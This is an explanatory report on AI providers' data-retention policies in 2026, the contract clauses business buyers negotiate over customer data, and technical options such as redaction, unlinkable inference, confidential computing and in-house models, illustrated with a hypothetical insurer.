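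Temporary ZDR on Bedrock ends on December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will keep all traffic to these models for up to 30 days for automated checks. Its documentation still describes customer-held storage as a plan, but Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the places where EFS is already available. An insurer that uses Fable on Bedrock would benefit from finding out which is right before the new year.

### The companies that still held back

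EFS did not satisfy everyone. In mid-September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large companies were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of Fable. The details come from 李's Chinese summary of that report, *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software and offers other companies' AI models through it, stopped supplying Fable to its customers and demanded zero data retention (ZDR) that Anthropic could never revoke. A large American electric utility dropped a test of Fable for core power infrastructure after Anthropic refused the same demand, though it still uses Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. Letting customers hold the records themselves would not have met this demand, because Anthropic kept the right to cancel that option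 too.

Both sides have a reasonable position. A utility that builds a model into its grid operations cannot quickly remove it when the terms change. But if Anthropic promised irrevocable ZDR for all its models, it would give up stored records for future models whose abilities nobody yet knows. Palantir also has a commercial interest in the dispute. It gives customers a handbook on negotiating ZDR with AI providers and had secured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ZDR terms, so it gains if businesses see it as the safe way to buy AI.

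Other companies sorted their work by sensitivity. Nvidia used Fable for tasks such as open-source software, which involve little confidential information, and its own Nemotron models to monitor its supply chain. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, said that ZDR should be on by default. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Fable on its proprietary cybersecurity software. The drug maker Novo Nordisk let employees use Claude with public and general material but not with proprietary data. The insurer could similarly give Fable its published policy wordings and send claim files to an older Claude model under ZDR.

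Some of the unease was about metadata, which ZDR does not cover. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, OpenAI says it uses metadata only "to better understand how our services are used". Yet 李 reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company uses some metadata to improve its models, including one it applied to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI counts improving its models as part of understanding how its services are used. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its usage data and does not train on it.

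### Whether customer-held records can serve both aims

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, resembles EFS. Software looks for patterns in records that the customer holds, or in records that OpenAI stores under keys that only the customer has. OpenAI is clearer than Anthropic about what it learns. It sees the category and severity of an alert but none of the content, and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. A customer can share the conversation if it wants to appeal. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start rolling it out in September.

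When Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, its employees may retrieve flagged items, so the customer has to trust Microsoft's reviewers instead of supplying its own.

OpenAI kept offering ZDR on its most capable models while it built the new system, so a provider can release a frontier model to businesses without storing their data, though this does not show how much misuse OpenAI missed. Anthropic's own conduct is stronger evidence, because from September it let selected customers use Fable with no stored records. It must have thought the risk acceptable for companies it had vetted, at least for a few months and with its real-time filters running. This weakens the case for applying the June rule to every customer, but not the case for monitoring the riskier ones.

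Moving the records to the customer deals with most of the privacy objection, because a hacker who broke into Anthropic would not find the insurer's stored files and no Anthropic reviewer would be reading about claimants' injuries. But the copy still exists, and *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that where a mandatory copy sits is a separate question from whether there is one at all.

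The extra copy matters little for claim files, since the insurer already holds the originals. It matters more for a question that a company lawyer types once and would never have written down elsewhere. An opponent in a lawsuit could ask the insurer for those records. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. As of August, neither company had addressed whether a court could demand logs stored on a customer's servers in a case against the AI company.

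Customer-held records should work well against a thief with one company's key. The insurer knows what its staff normally do, and can probably spot an odd request faster than a reviewer at Anthropic. These records work less well against an attacker who spreads the job over keys stolen from ten companies, because each company then holds a tenth of the evidence. Such attacks were a large part of Anthropic's reason for keeping data. The monitoring software might compare alerts between customers without moving any text, but Anthropic has not said whether it does.

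Another problem is that if the customer is the one misusing the model, the alert goes to the culprit. Anthropic would then have to rely on its real-time filters, which it called insufficient in June. It also gives up data it could use to improve its classifiers, although one stated purpose of the June rule was to reduce false alarms. These weaknesses matter little for an insurer or a bank that uses the model internally, but much more for a company that resells access to the public, since the person misusing the model may be a stranger to the company that receives the alert.

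## The buyers' case: audits, data discovery and fixed damages in the contract

Palantir and the electric utility wanted Anthropic to give up its right to cancel ZDR. Lawyers for buyers want many more promises of this kind in the signed contract. A provider can rewrite a web page at any time, and a customer is unlikely to notice if the provider breaks a promise. Even a customer who notices may struggle to prove a loss. If a model learned the insurer's way of spotting staged accidents, the insurer would have to show that the provider used its files, that the model improved as a result, and that a rival used the model to take business from the insurer. Buyers therefore want the contract to give them audit rights, require the provider to search for their data, and fix the damages for a leak in advance.

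Fixed damages do little to deter breaches without a right to investigate. If the insurer has a one in ten chance of discovering a secret breach, a fixed payment of $1 million costs a dishonest provider only $100,000 on average.

The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade group, published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* in July 2026. The toolkit, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, contains a model contract for buyers. Six of the nine authors work for large companies such as Caterpillar and Capital One, and the text openly favours the customer. For many clauses, it gives an opening demand, the objections to expect and a weaker fallback.

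The table adapts the main clauses for the insurer. The clauses on permitted uses, audits, deletion and breach notice are based on the toolkit. The toolkit has no clause on ZDR, consent to subprocessors, liquidated damages or a higher cap for leaks, so those samples are illustrations. The samples on searches and exit are also illustrations.

| Clause | Sample in plain words | Possible compromise |
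| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted uses | The provider uses the insurer's data only to serve the insurer, obey the law, and deal with abuse and faults | It may also use irreversibly anonymised data |
| Lasting ZDR | No later change of terms can end ZDR | ZDR lasts for named models until the contract ends |
| Audit | Once a year, and after any incident, the insurer's auditor may see records and interview staff | An assurance report in most years, and an independent auditor if something goes wrong |
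| Search | On request, the provider reports every place where it holds a given file | The provider searches by request number |
| Deletion | The provider deletes all copies within 30 days of an instruction, and an officer certifies it | Flagged text may stay longer |
| Breach notice | The provider gives notice within 24 hours of discovering a breach | 72 hours from confirming it |
| Subprocessors | No new company handles the files without the insurer's consent | Advance notice, with a right to object and leave |
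| Higher cap | The provider pays up to five years' fees for a leak | A smaller multiple, or a higher price |
| Liquidated damages | The provider pays $25 for each leaked file | Fixed sums only for lesser breaches that are easy to prove |
| Exit | If the provider worsens its terms, the insurer may leave and recover unused fees | A refund only for serious changes |

### Limits on use and storage

A list of permitted uses saves the customer from predicting every way a provider might exploit its data. Bridge and colleagues add an explicit ban on training, benchmarking and evaluating models with the data, even after the provider has anonymised it. This would bar a provider from turning claim files into test questions, one of the uses that Dinneen and Vagle thought the standard promises might miss. But the permitted uses include preventing abuse, so the toolkit, like OpenAI's agreement, leaves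 it unclear whether a provider may train a misuse classifier on the files. The parties would need to add a sentence to settle this.

Providers often reply that anonymised data harms nobody. The toolkit's fallback lets them use irreversibly anonymised data to improve their services, as long as it includes no confidential information. But the toolkit elsewhere defines all customer data as confidential, so the fallback, read literally, permits no such use. A careful lawyer for the provider would ask for a redraft.

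Bridge and colleagues treat metadata separately. A provider may combine usage records from several customers to make its service more reliable, but it may not use anything derived mainly from inputs or outputs. That should rule out using the labels a classifier attaches to claim files, although OpenAI calls such labels metadata. Bridge and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum number of customers for each combined figure. This is sensible because if a figure covered only two insurers, either could subtract its own share and learn the other's.

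An engineer who helps the insurer set up its fraud checks may see why they work and later apply the idea to the general model without copying any files. Bridge and colleagues call this "insight laundering", and no contract wording fully deals with it.

The toolkit's storage terms would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's June rule. They allow a provider to keep data for as long as the service requires, and then give it 30 days to delete the data after the customer tells it to. Anthropic's rule was also 30 days. A customer that wants nothing stored needs a separate ZDR clause stating that it overrides any later policy.

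The provider objects that it cannot know what its future models will be able to do. As a compromise, an order form could promise ZDR for each model it names until the contract ends. This would put into the contract what Anthropic did in practice when it left its older models under their existing terms. The provider could still avoid the promise by retiring the model, so the insurer would also want the toolkit's clause on versions, which keeps a model available for at least 12 months from its release and then requires 90 days' notice before withdrawal.

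If a severe risk emerged in a named model, the contract could let the provider suspend service but not start storing data. An insurer could probably tolerate a few days without summaries, but a power utility might find losing the service worse than having its data stored.

### Audits in rising steps

Bridge and colleagues call audit rights the "primary enforcement mechanism" for promises that are otherwise hard to verify. Under their clause, the customer or its auditor can audit the provider once a year. They can see the provider's latest assurance report and summaries of its penetration tests (in which hired hackers look for weaknesses), interview staff, and get any other information reasonably needed to check compliance. The customer can ask for more audits after a security incident or if its regulator requires them.

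The clause is seriously flawed because it covers compliance only with the toolkit's security section, and the ban on training is in other sections. The insurer could demand evidence that the provider encrypts its claim files, but the provider could decline to say whether it had trained on them. The audit clauses in the providers' own data addenda have a similar gap. Bridge and colleagues nevertheless recommend this clause as a protection against insight laundering. A customer can fix the clause by changing a few words so that the audit covers the whole agreement.

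Providers strongly resist visits to their premises, partly to protect their trade secrets. Auditing in steps would remove much of this objection, because in most years the customer would go no further than the assurance report.

The next step is a questionnaire about matters that the report leaves out. The insurer might ask whether any test set built since January contains its content. It may have no way to check the reply, but someone at the provider must find out and put an answer in writing. If the contract makes a false answer a breach, the insurer also gains a claim that is easier to prove than misuse of the data.

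If the answers are evasive, an outside auditor could examine the provider's records and report only its conclusions. Bridge and colleagues say that providers sometimes accept an independent auditor bound to secrecy, or a joint audit for several customers. The insurer could carry out its own inspection only after a breach, or when an auditor finds that an earlier answer was false. The toolkit does not specify who pays for audits. The insurer could offer to pay unless the auditor finds a serious breach, which would discourage it from requesting unnecessary audits.

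Sellers that campaign for data control also prefer to supply documents. Palantir (2026), for example, offers British public bodies its assurance report, a letter about its penetration tests and a security certificate, at most once a calendar year.

How much any of these steps would reveal about secret training is a separate matter, since an auditor sees mainly what the provider shows.

### Searching and deleting

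A customer cannot ask a provider to delete a copy that neither of them knows about, so buyers also want the contract to make the provider search for copies. The toolkit requires this only for personal data, where the provider must supply tools that find, change or delete what it holds about a particular person. These tools would help a claimant who wanted a medical report removed, but the insurer could not use them to trace its fraud-detection rules, because those rules don't name anyone.

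Providers prefer to promise only "reasonable efforts", and they have a privacy argument for this. To find every mention of a claimant, a provider would have to search the text of logs that its staff normally cannot open, or build an index of names that would attract thieves.

Searching by request number would avoid most of this. The insurer would record the number of each request beside the claim it concerned, and the provider would report where it still held anything under that number, including on subprocessors' machines. Microsoft already retrieves flagged items by request number. The search would miss any copy that had lost its number, such as a passage pasted into a test set, so the duty should also cover copies the provider knows about from other records.

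The toolkit's deletion clause is much stronger than its search clause. It covers logs, caches and embeddings as well as ordinary copies, because a provider might otherwise delete the original file and keep everything made from it. An officer of the provider must certify which categories of data it deleted and when. Backups may last another 90 days, so a copy of a claim file could survive for 120 days after the insurer asked for its deletion. Bridge and colleagues advise customers to insist on the 90-day limit, because an exception for ordinary backup "rotation" could otherwise last indefinitely.

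This clause conflicts with misuse monitoring because it makes exceptions for backups and legal duties, but none for text that a provider has flagged as dangerous. If Anthropic signed it, the company could no longer keep the insurer's flagged conversations for two years against the insurer's wishes. Anthropic would have good reason to object, because a customer misusing the model could order Anthropic to destroy the evidence. A fair exception would cover only flagged text, set a time limit, and require the provider to report how many of the customer's conversations it was keeping.

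Bridge and colleagues do not ask for deletion from the model because they consider it generally infeasible. They rely instead on the training ban to keep the data out. If a provider breaks that ban, the deletion clause gives the insurer no remedy.

### Breach notice and subprocessors

Quick notice lets a customer change passwords, warn the people affected and preserve evidence. The toolkit's opening position is notice within 24 hours of the provider discovering an actual or suspected breach, and its fallback is 72 hours from the provider's "confirmation" of the breach. The change from discovery to confirmation could delay notice by more than the extra two days, because a provider might investigate for three weeks before confirming anything, and the 72 hours would start only then. Bridge and colleagues advise customers who accept the fallback to insist on a preliminary warning as soon as the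 provider suspects a breach.

They also argue that slow notice would prevent a customer from meeting the 72-hour deadline in the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. This overstates the problem, because the deadline runs from when the customer becomes aware of the breach, which will usually be when the provider tells it. Slow notice would do more harm to the claimants, who would not know to watch their bank accounts.

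Anthropic's standard 48 hours is already close to the toolkit's requirement, so the insurer would gain more by extending the duty beyond personal data to its own confidential business information.

Some of the toolkit's terms are also too broad. It requires notice of any AI security incident that affects the service, including prompt injection (hidden instructions that trick a model) and mere attempts to copy a model. A large provider probably sees such attempts every day, so it would have to send constant warnings, and each incident would entitle the customer to an extra audit. A provider could reasonably ask to limit both duties to incidents that may have exposed the customer's own data.

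Customers want a say over subprocessors because each new one gives hackers another place to steal data from, as Notion's customers learned from the Fireworks hack. The main advice at a February 2026 roundtable held by the law firm Loeb & Loeb was to learn about every component of an AI product, and the terms attached to each, before drafting any protections.

A provider with thousands of customers cannot let each of them veto a new data centre. Advance notice is more realistic, with a right to object and to end the contract if the provider goes ahead. The contract should also make the provider responsible for its subprocessors' breaches. Otherwise, the insurer may be left with a claim against a company it has no contract with.

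### Putting a price on a leak

Intellectual property specialists wrote the toolkit, so it is strongest on copyright. Under its terms, a provider must cover the customer's losses if someone claims that the model infringes their rights, and the contract's general liability cap does not apply. The toolkit includes no such uncapped duty for leaks. If the general cap were one year's fees, the most the insurer could recover for a leak of all 400,000 files would be $2 million, or $5 each. A cap of five years' fees would raise that to $10 million, or $25 each.

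A higher cap raises only the maximum the insurer could recover. The insurer would still have to prove its loss. Proving the cost of posting letters to claimants would be easy, but proving the value of its know-how would be very hard. With liquidated damages, the insurer would not have to prove its loss. The provider would owe $25 for each leaked file, perhaps up to the higher cap, whether or not anybody misused the file. Courts can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to what it protects, so the parties would need a reason for choosing $25.

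The toolkit sets fixed compensation for failures far less serious than a leak. If the service is unavailable for more than about seven hours in a month, the customer receives a credit of half that month's fees, or roughly $83,000 for the insurer. Providers are used to such credits, and according to Bridge and colleagues they typically argue that the credits should be the customer's only remedy. But the toolkit sets no fixed compensation for exposing every claim file the insurer has. It is hard to establish whether any AI customer has obtained such a term, since companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate.

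Providers have good reasons to accept fixed compensation for outages but refuse it for leaks. Outages are frequent, easy to measure and cheap to compensate, unlike leaks. Under a flat price per file, a provider would also owe as much for a file that it sent to the wrong customer, who deleted it unread, as for one that criminals sold.

Fixed sums work better for the duties related to a leak. A contract could require the provider to pay $10,000 for each day that a breach notice or deletion certificate is late, and a larger sum for using a subprocessor that the customer had rejected. The provider controls whether it meets these duties, and the customer can easily prove when it hasn't. These sums would not compensate the insurer for a serious leak, but they would give the provider a reason to report one promptly.

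Exit rights are customers' remaining form of pressure. If the insurer pays for a year in advance and the terms worsen after six months, a refund of unused fees would be worth $1 million. The toolkit provides refunds when the service repeatedly falls short or an infringement claim makes it unusable, and customers could extend these refunds to leaks and changes in the rules on data. It also gives the customer 90 days of help moving to another provider, though Bridge and colleagues expect providers to cut this to 30.

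According to Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care*, too many AI contracts do not address what happens to data and models after termination. This is a particular problem for customers that have paid for fine-tuning, because providers often refuse to hand over the altered weights. An insurer that leaves, for example, may have to train a replacement from its own past claims. The more a customer has invested in fine-tuning, the less its provider has to worry about losing it.

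### What buyers obtain

Bridge and colleagues say that providers almost always agree that customers own the data they send, and they warn lawyers not to waste bargaining strength on the point. The basic limits on use are also easy to get. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that state, lists terms a law firm should look for in an AI contract. Its list of acceptable purposes nearly matches the one in OpenAI's standard agreement, so a small firm can follow that part of the advice without negotiating.

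Beyond this, Bridge and colleagues expect providers to resist. Providers tend to replace specific security duties with "commercially reasonable efforts", offer summaries instead of audits, keep wide discretion over subprocessors, and decline to guarantee that customers who share a model will be kept separate. This account reflects the experience of lawyers who negotiate for buyers and does not show how often each demand succeeds.

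The dispute over Anthropic's June rule gives better evidence of who has power. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous consultant who describes customers' response as an "almost allergic reaction". The consultant's firm works closely with Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate. Buyers won Anthropic's later concessions because they could turn to OpenAI, which still offered zero data retention. The clauses in their existing contracts don't seem to have helped.

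Competition did not win buyers irrevocable zero data retention (ZDR). *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (Reuters, 2026) listed Palantir among the companies that might restrict or stop their use of OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. But Palantir's technology chief said in an interview reported in November that the company was still working with both developers (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). A company's threat to leave is less convincing when its own customers want the best models.

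Besides its handbook on negotiating ZDR, Palantir published nine points on "AI sovereignty" in June, urging institutions to keep control of their data and of the weights of the models they use. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto takes aim at the labs*, calls this "a pitch dressed as a principle", because Palantir sells software to customers who want that control. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, similarly warned in July that customers of AI developers give up proprietary knowledge on top of the money they pay. Microsoft competes with those developers for customers. The warnings may be right, but neither company is a neutral adviser on how much protection a customer needs.

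A customer has a stronger negotiating position if it can run an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, on machines it controls. Forlini reports growing interest in this, but notes that the customer needs more technical skill, becomes responsible for security, and may have to accept a weaker model. A weaker model may be good enough for summarising claim files, so this alternative is more believable for the insurer than for a software company that needs the best available model for programming.

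Most customers still have little leverage on their own. Published model clauses may at least help small buyers know what to ask for.

Renewal is the natural time to ask for these terms. In *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, Palazzolo describes hearing many stories of big customers renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers, at a time when software sellers traditionally try to persuade customers to spend more. If a provider wants the insurer to commit to $3 million next year, the insurer can ask for something in return. It is unlikely to get the irrevocable ZDR that a utility was refused, but it has a better chance of getting an audit clause that covers training and a breach notice that covers its fraud rules, because an honest provider would lose little by agreeing to either.

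## The case for keeping data where the provider cannot read it

Customers need audit rights and damages because the provider can read their files. If it couldn't, they would not have to catch a breach, prove a loss or win an arbitration. Dinneen and Vagle argue that even a perfectly written contract won't deter a provider that expects to gain more from a breach than it would have to pay. They say private clouds, open models and a technique called unlinkable inference would make it harder for providers to learn from customers in secret.

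Technical barriers may also matter more as training methods change. Dinneen and Vagle describe continual learning, an emerging set of methods that would update a model directly from its conversations with customers, without needing to store them first. A provider using these methods could comply fully with ZDR and still break its promise not to train on customer data, and an auditor would find no stored copy.

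Most technical safeguards change whom the insurer has to trust, but few make misuse impossible. The table starts with the options that require the most trust.

| Option | Who can still read the claim files | What the insurer still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing sensitive details before sending | The provider, except for the removed details | Its own software to find every such detail |
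| Separate cloud tenancy | The provider or cloud company | The operator's staff and promises |
| Unlinkable inference | The provider, without the sender's name | The relay that hides the name, and the text not to reveal it |
| Confidential computing | Only the software in protected memory | The chip maker, that software and the data centre's physical security |
| A model on the company's own servers | The insurer's own staff | Its own security |
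| A machine with no network connection | People with access to the machine | Those people, and what they carry in and out |

### Hiding the names, or the sender

The cheapest option is redaction. A model rarely needs a claimant's name to summarise an injury claim, so software on the insurer's side can replace each name and account number with a placeholder such as "Person 1", keep a list of the replacements, and restore the real names when the summary comes back.

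Redaction works less well on details that identify someone only in combination. A file about a trapeze artist who broke a hip in Leeds in March could identify the person without a name. Staff are also poor judges of what to remove. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 Americans judged what an AI model could infer about people from snippets of text, and they did only a little better than chance. Some identifying details are essential to the work. A model can't detect a ring of staged accidents, for example, if redaction hides that the same garage appears in nine claims. Redaction also leaves the insurer's know-how exposed.

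A separate cloud tenancy gives the customer its own machines, or its own closed-off copy of the service, so that it doesn't share memory with other customers. One reason to want this is that a cached prompt gets a faster reply. If customers share a cache, someone can send a guessed text and tell from the speed of the reply whether another customer recently sent the same text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran statistical tests on response times and found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers warned them.

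A commenter in *ZK API Usage Credits*, a forum thread about paying for AI anonymously, describes a similar flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running models. An observer could use response times to tell whether two requests began with the same eight tokens, with an accuracy score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. vLLM's developers have fixed the flaw, but the commenter argues that any shared cache will leak something unless its designers specifically prevent it. The danger to claim files is small because an attacker would have to guess the text in advance, and a medical report would be harder to guess than the insurer's standing instructions.

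The operator can still read files kept on separate machines. Unlinkable inference also leaves the files readable, but it hides who sent them. A relay company sells credits, strips the account name, network address and other metadata from each request, and passes the text to the provider. The relay can issue its credits with blind signatures, a cryptographic method that lets it sign a credit without seeing the serial number. When a customer later spends the credit, the relay cannot tell who bought it.

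Two doctoral students, Ken Liu and Erik Chi, run the Open Anonymity Project, which offers such a service. In Brave's podcast episode *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Liu says the relay must not see the prompts, or everyone's data will collect there instead. Liu also concedes that a prompt's text can identify its sender. Many people might ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, but someone who uploads a CV and then begins a therapy session has revealed who they are.

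*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a provider could identify who wrote a conversation from its content. The researchers took real conversations with AI models and assumed the provider knew who wrote the oldest three quarters. They then tried to match the newest quarter to those users by converting each conversation into an embedding and finding the closest known one. This method correctly identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of coding agent users and for up to about 10 percent of general chat users. At the same setting, it also mistook about 10 percent of the people the provider had never seen for known users.

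The result for programmers is less certain because it comes from only about 30 known users. But the conversations were short, typically around 50 words of user text, and rewriting them to remove names and stylistic habits made almost no difference. An insurer would be easier to recognise than most of these people, since its claim files include its letterhead and policy numbers.

It would also lose its contract. An anonymous customer cannot get a data processing addendum or approval for ZDR, and has nobody to claim damages from. Unlinkable inference is therefore better suited to individuals with private questions than to a company with 400,000 medical reports.

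### How confidential inference works

Encryption has long protected data on disks and as it crosses networks. But a model has to work on readable text, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, so an ordinary server holds the data unencrypted in its memory. Confidential computing protects that memory too. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, which keeps the data safe even if someone has taken over the operating system.

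For one claim file, the process runs like this:

1. The provider starts the model's software inside protected memory. The chip encrypts the contents with a key that the provider's administrators cannot obtain.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The result is a hardware attestation.
3. The insurer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with one published for software that somebody has inspected. If the provider has altered even one line of the program, the hashes differ.
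4. If everything matches, the two machines agree on an encryption key and the insurer sends the file.
5. The protected machine decrypts the file and runs the model. It then encrypts and signs the answer before sending it out.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford laboratory that built such a system, adds that the machines should create a new key for every session, so that someone who stole a long-term key still could not read past conversations. If the insurer uploads its files in advance, as it would for a batch, it can encrypt them and leave the key with a separate key server, which releases it only to a machine that passes the check. Confidential AI, which sells confidential hosting, describes this arrangement in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. The arrangement lets many machines share a key as they start up and shut down.

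AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. Nvidia shipped its first confidential GPU in 2023, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. Google Cloud rents out machines that use newer Nvidia chips and encrypt data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU.

Developers have their own reason to want this technology: it can hide a model's weights from the cloud company that hosts it. A design paper by Anthropic and the security firm Irregular describes protecting both the customer's data and the model from the cloud company. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that a thief would then have to break the same protection to steal the weights as to read customers' prompts. A developer is less likely to neglect that protection if its own most valuable asset depends on it.

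Another approach, fully homomorphic encryption, removes the need to trust the chip. The server computes on data that stays encrypted throughout, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. It is very slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a confidential computing system, cites an earlier encrypted system that produced about 0.2 tokens a second. On November 30 the start-up Belfort released a faster one, which runs a small model from 2024 at two tokens a second. De Poorter's announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, calls it a research preview. At two tokens a second, one copy of the model would need almost two years to write a 300-token summary of every claim file, even if it read the files instantly.

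### What the check leaves open

An attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but not that the program is safe. A program with a valid hash could still write every prompt to an ordinary disk. Hazy Research's guarantee that the operator can't read anything holds only if the customer runs or inspects the relevant code.

So audits are still needed with confidential computing, but they become much more useful, because an inspection of the code applies to every customer and remains valid until the hash changes. Kerner reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer that began offering confidential inference in September 2026, plans to publish the full software behind its service so that outside auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data. A larger developer may be more reluctant to publish the code that makes its models cheap to run.

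Events in November 2026 showed how much can go wrong around a sound lock. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, examined three small companies that advertise private inference:

- Phala suffered a breach through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected hardware. The server involved was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the protection was off.
- NEAR AI was using the protection when an attacker ran malicious code inside it. The company had never set a password for one of the model software's control functions, and a second flaw exposed that function to the internet.
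- Venice sent the key for encrypting answers outside the encrypted part of the message. An insider, or a hacker who reached its servers, could have substituted another key and read the answers. Miller does not report that anyone did.

Open code helps only if competent people read it, and few are paid to. Volunteer reviewers had warned in August that NEAR AI's controls needed no password, but they missed the rest of the attacker's route. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed the Venice flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software these companies rely on, and of no programme that pays researchers to report flaws in it.

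Phala's customers punished it quickly. OpenRouter, a marketplace that had sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, cut it off, and the traffic fell to zero after November 11.

An insurer could protect itself against Phala's mistake by having its own software refuse to send a file without a valid attestation. Its contract might also provide for liquidated damages when an attestation is missing or invalid, which is easy to record.

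Attacks on the hardware itself are harder to rule out. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected memory in current Intel and AMD server chips. They placed a small device between a memory module and its slot, observed the traffic and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can run a model on an unprotected machine that still appears to pass the attestation check, including the check on Nvidia's GPUs. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000.

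Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must have physical access and take over the core of the operating system. A remote hacker would struggle to do both, but a data centre's operator, one of the parties that confidential computing is meant to keep out, could do so easily. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD issued advisories, and SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of these features.

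This weakens the claim that the provider "cannot" read the data. But to read the insurer's files, the provider would now have to tamper with its own servers and forge attestations, and the technicians involved would know that it was fraud. That is much harder than having a manager reinterpret a policy. For extra protection, a customer could choose a service in which one company writes the software and another controls the building, so that the fraud would require people at both companies to take part.

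TEE.fail is one of several flaws found in protected hardware. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists flaws from 2023, 2024 and 2025, at least one of which could be exploited with software alone. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, contrasts such hardware with messaging apps such as Signal, whose privacy rests on mathematics. The comparison is fair, but few companies could send a claim file to a frontier model under Signal's standard, because the model has to read the file.

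Confidential computing also leaves metadata visible. The provider still knows who its customer is, and can see when requests arrive and roughly how long they are.

### What a customer can buy

OpenAI is the furthest along of the leading developers. It introduced Private Inference in September 2026 and began testing it with a few customers on November 25. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI is still building up the hardware for a wider launch and has given no date. The service is in alpha and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI pairs it with the automated misuse checks announced in August, so sealing the hardware doesn't have to end safety monitoring.

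Anthropic's paper with Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, describes how confidential inference could work. Anthropic now offers worried businesses EFS, which stores monitoring records with the customer but doesn't guarantee that the model's memory is sealed. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates a chance of about 70 percent that both companies will launch confidential services by mid-2027.

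Apple, Google and Meta have all built systems of this kind, but Pham and colleagues note that these systems work only with certain models or providers. Apple's system handles requests from Apple devices, so the insurer could not use it to process a claims archive. Businesses can instead rent confidential machines from Google, Microsoft or Amazon and install a model themselves. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for many of these machines.

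A customer that is content with an open model can buy confidential inference today at a modest price. Phala's *Private Inference* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, at $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. If each of the insurer's files came to 25,000 tokens, summarising all 400,000 once would cost about $21,000. An agent that reread every file 20 times would cost far more, but the price of the hardware is clearly not the main obstacle. Phala's record in November would give the insurer more reason to hesitate.

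### Running the model in-house

The insurer could avoid the provider altogether by running a model on its own servers. No outside company would then receive the claim files or be able to change the retention rules or withdraw the model.

The main objection used to be that open models weren't good enough, but that objection is now much weaker. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores in December and put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed ones. If the insurer was satisfied with the best closed model's summaries in September, it could probably be satisfied with an open model's now. Benchmarks don't cover everything, so the insurer would still want to test both models on its own past claims. A company that cannot use Chinese models faces a wider gap, since Raschka put the best American open model about six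 months behind.

NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* goes further, claiming that strong open models "can deliver frontier capabilities" with the right supporting software. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this claim because it makes open models and sells the chips that run them.

For a company that runs its own model, the expense of hardware and staff is now a bigger drawback than the loss of quality. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) observe in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* that large models need massive computing and storage resources, which pushes many users towards smaller models. They propose a protocol that lets a customer hand the work to an outside server without revealing the data. Microsoft has offered at least one large customer an AI system that runs entirely on private servers, and its price is a rough guide for companies that prefer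 to own the machines. 李 reports that the system would cost several million dollars over a number of years, and the customer was still considering it in September.

The insurer would also need engineers to install updates, fix faults at night and keep hackers out. Six engineers at $200,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year, more than half of what the insurer now pays its provider. A bank with a large technology department might already employ them, but a small law firm could not justify hiring even one, and its system would probably be less secure than the provider's.

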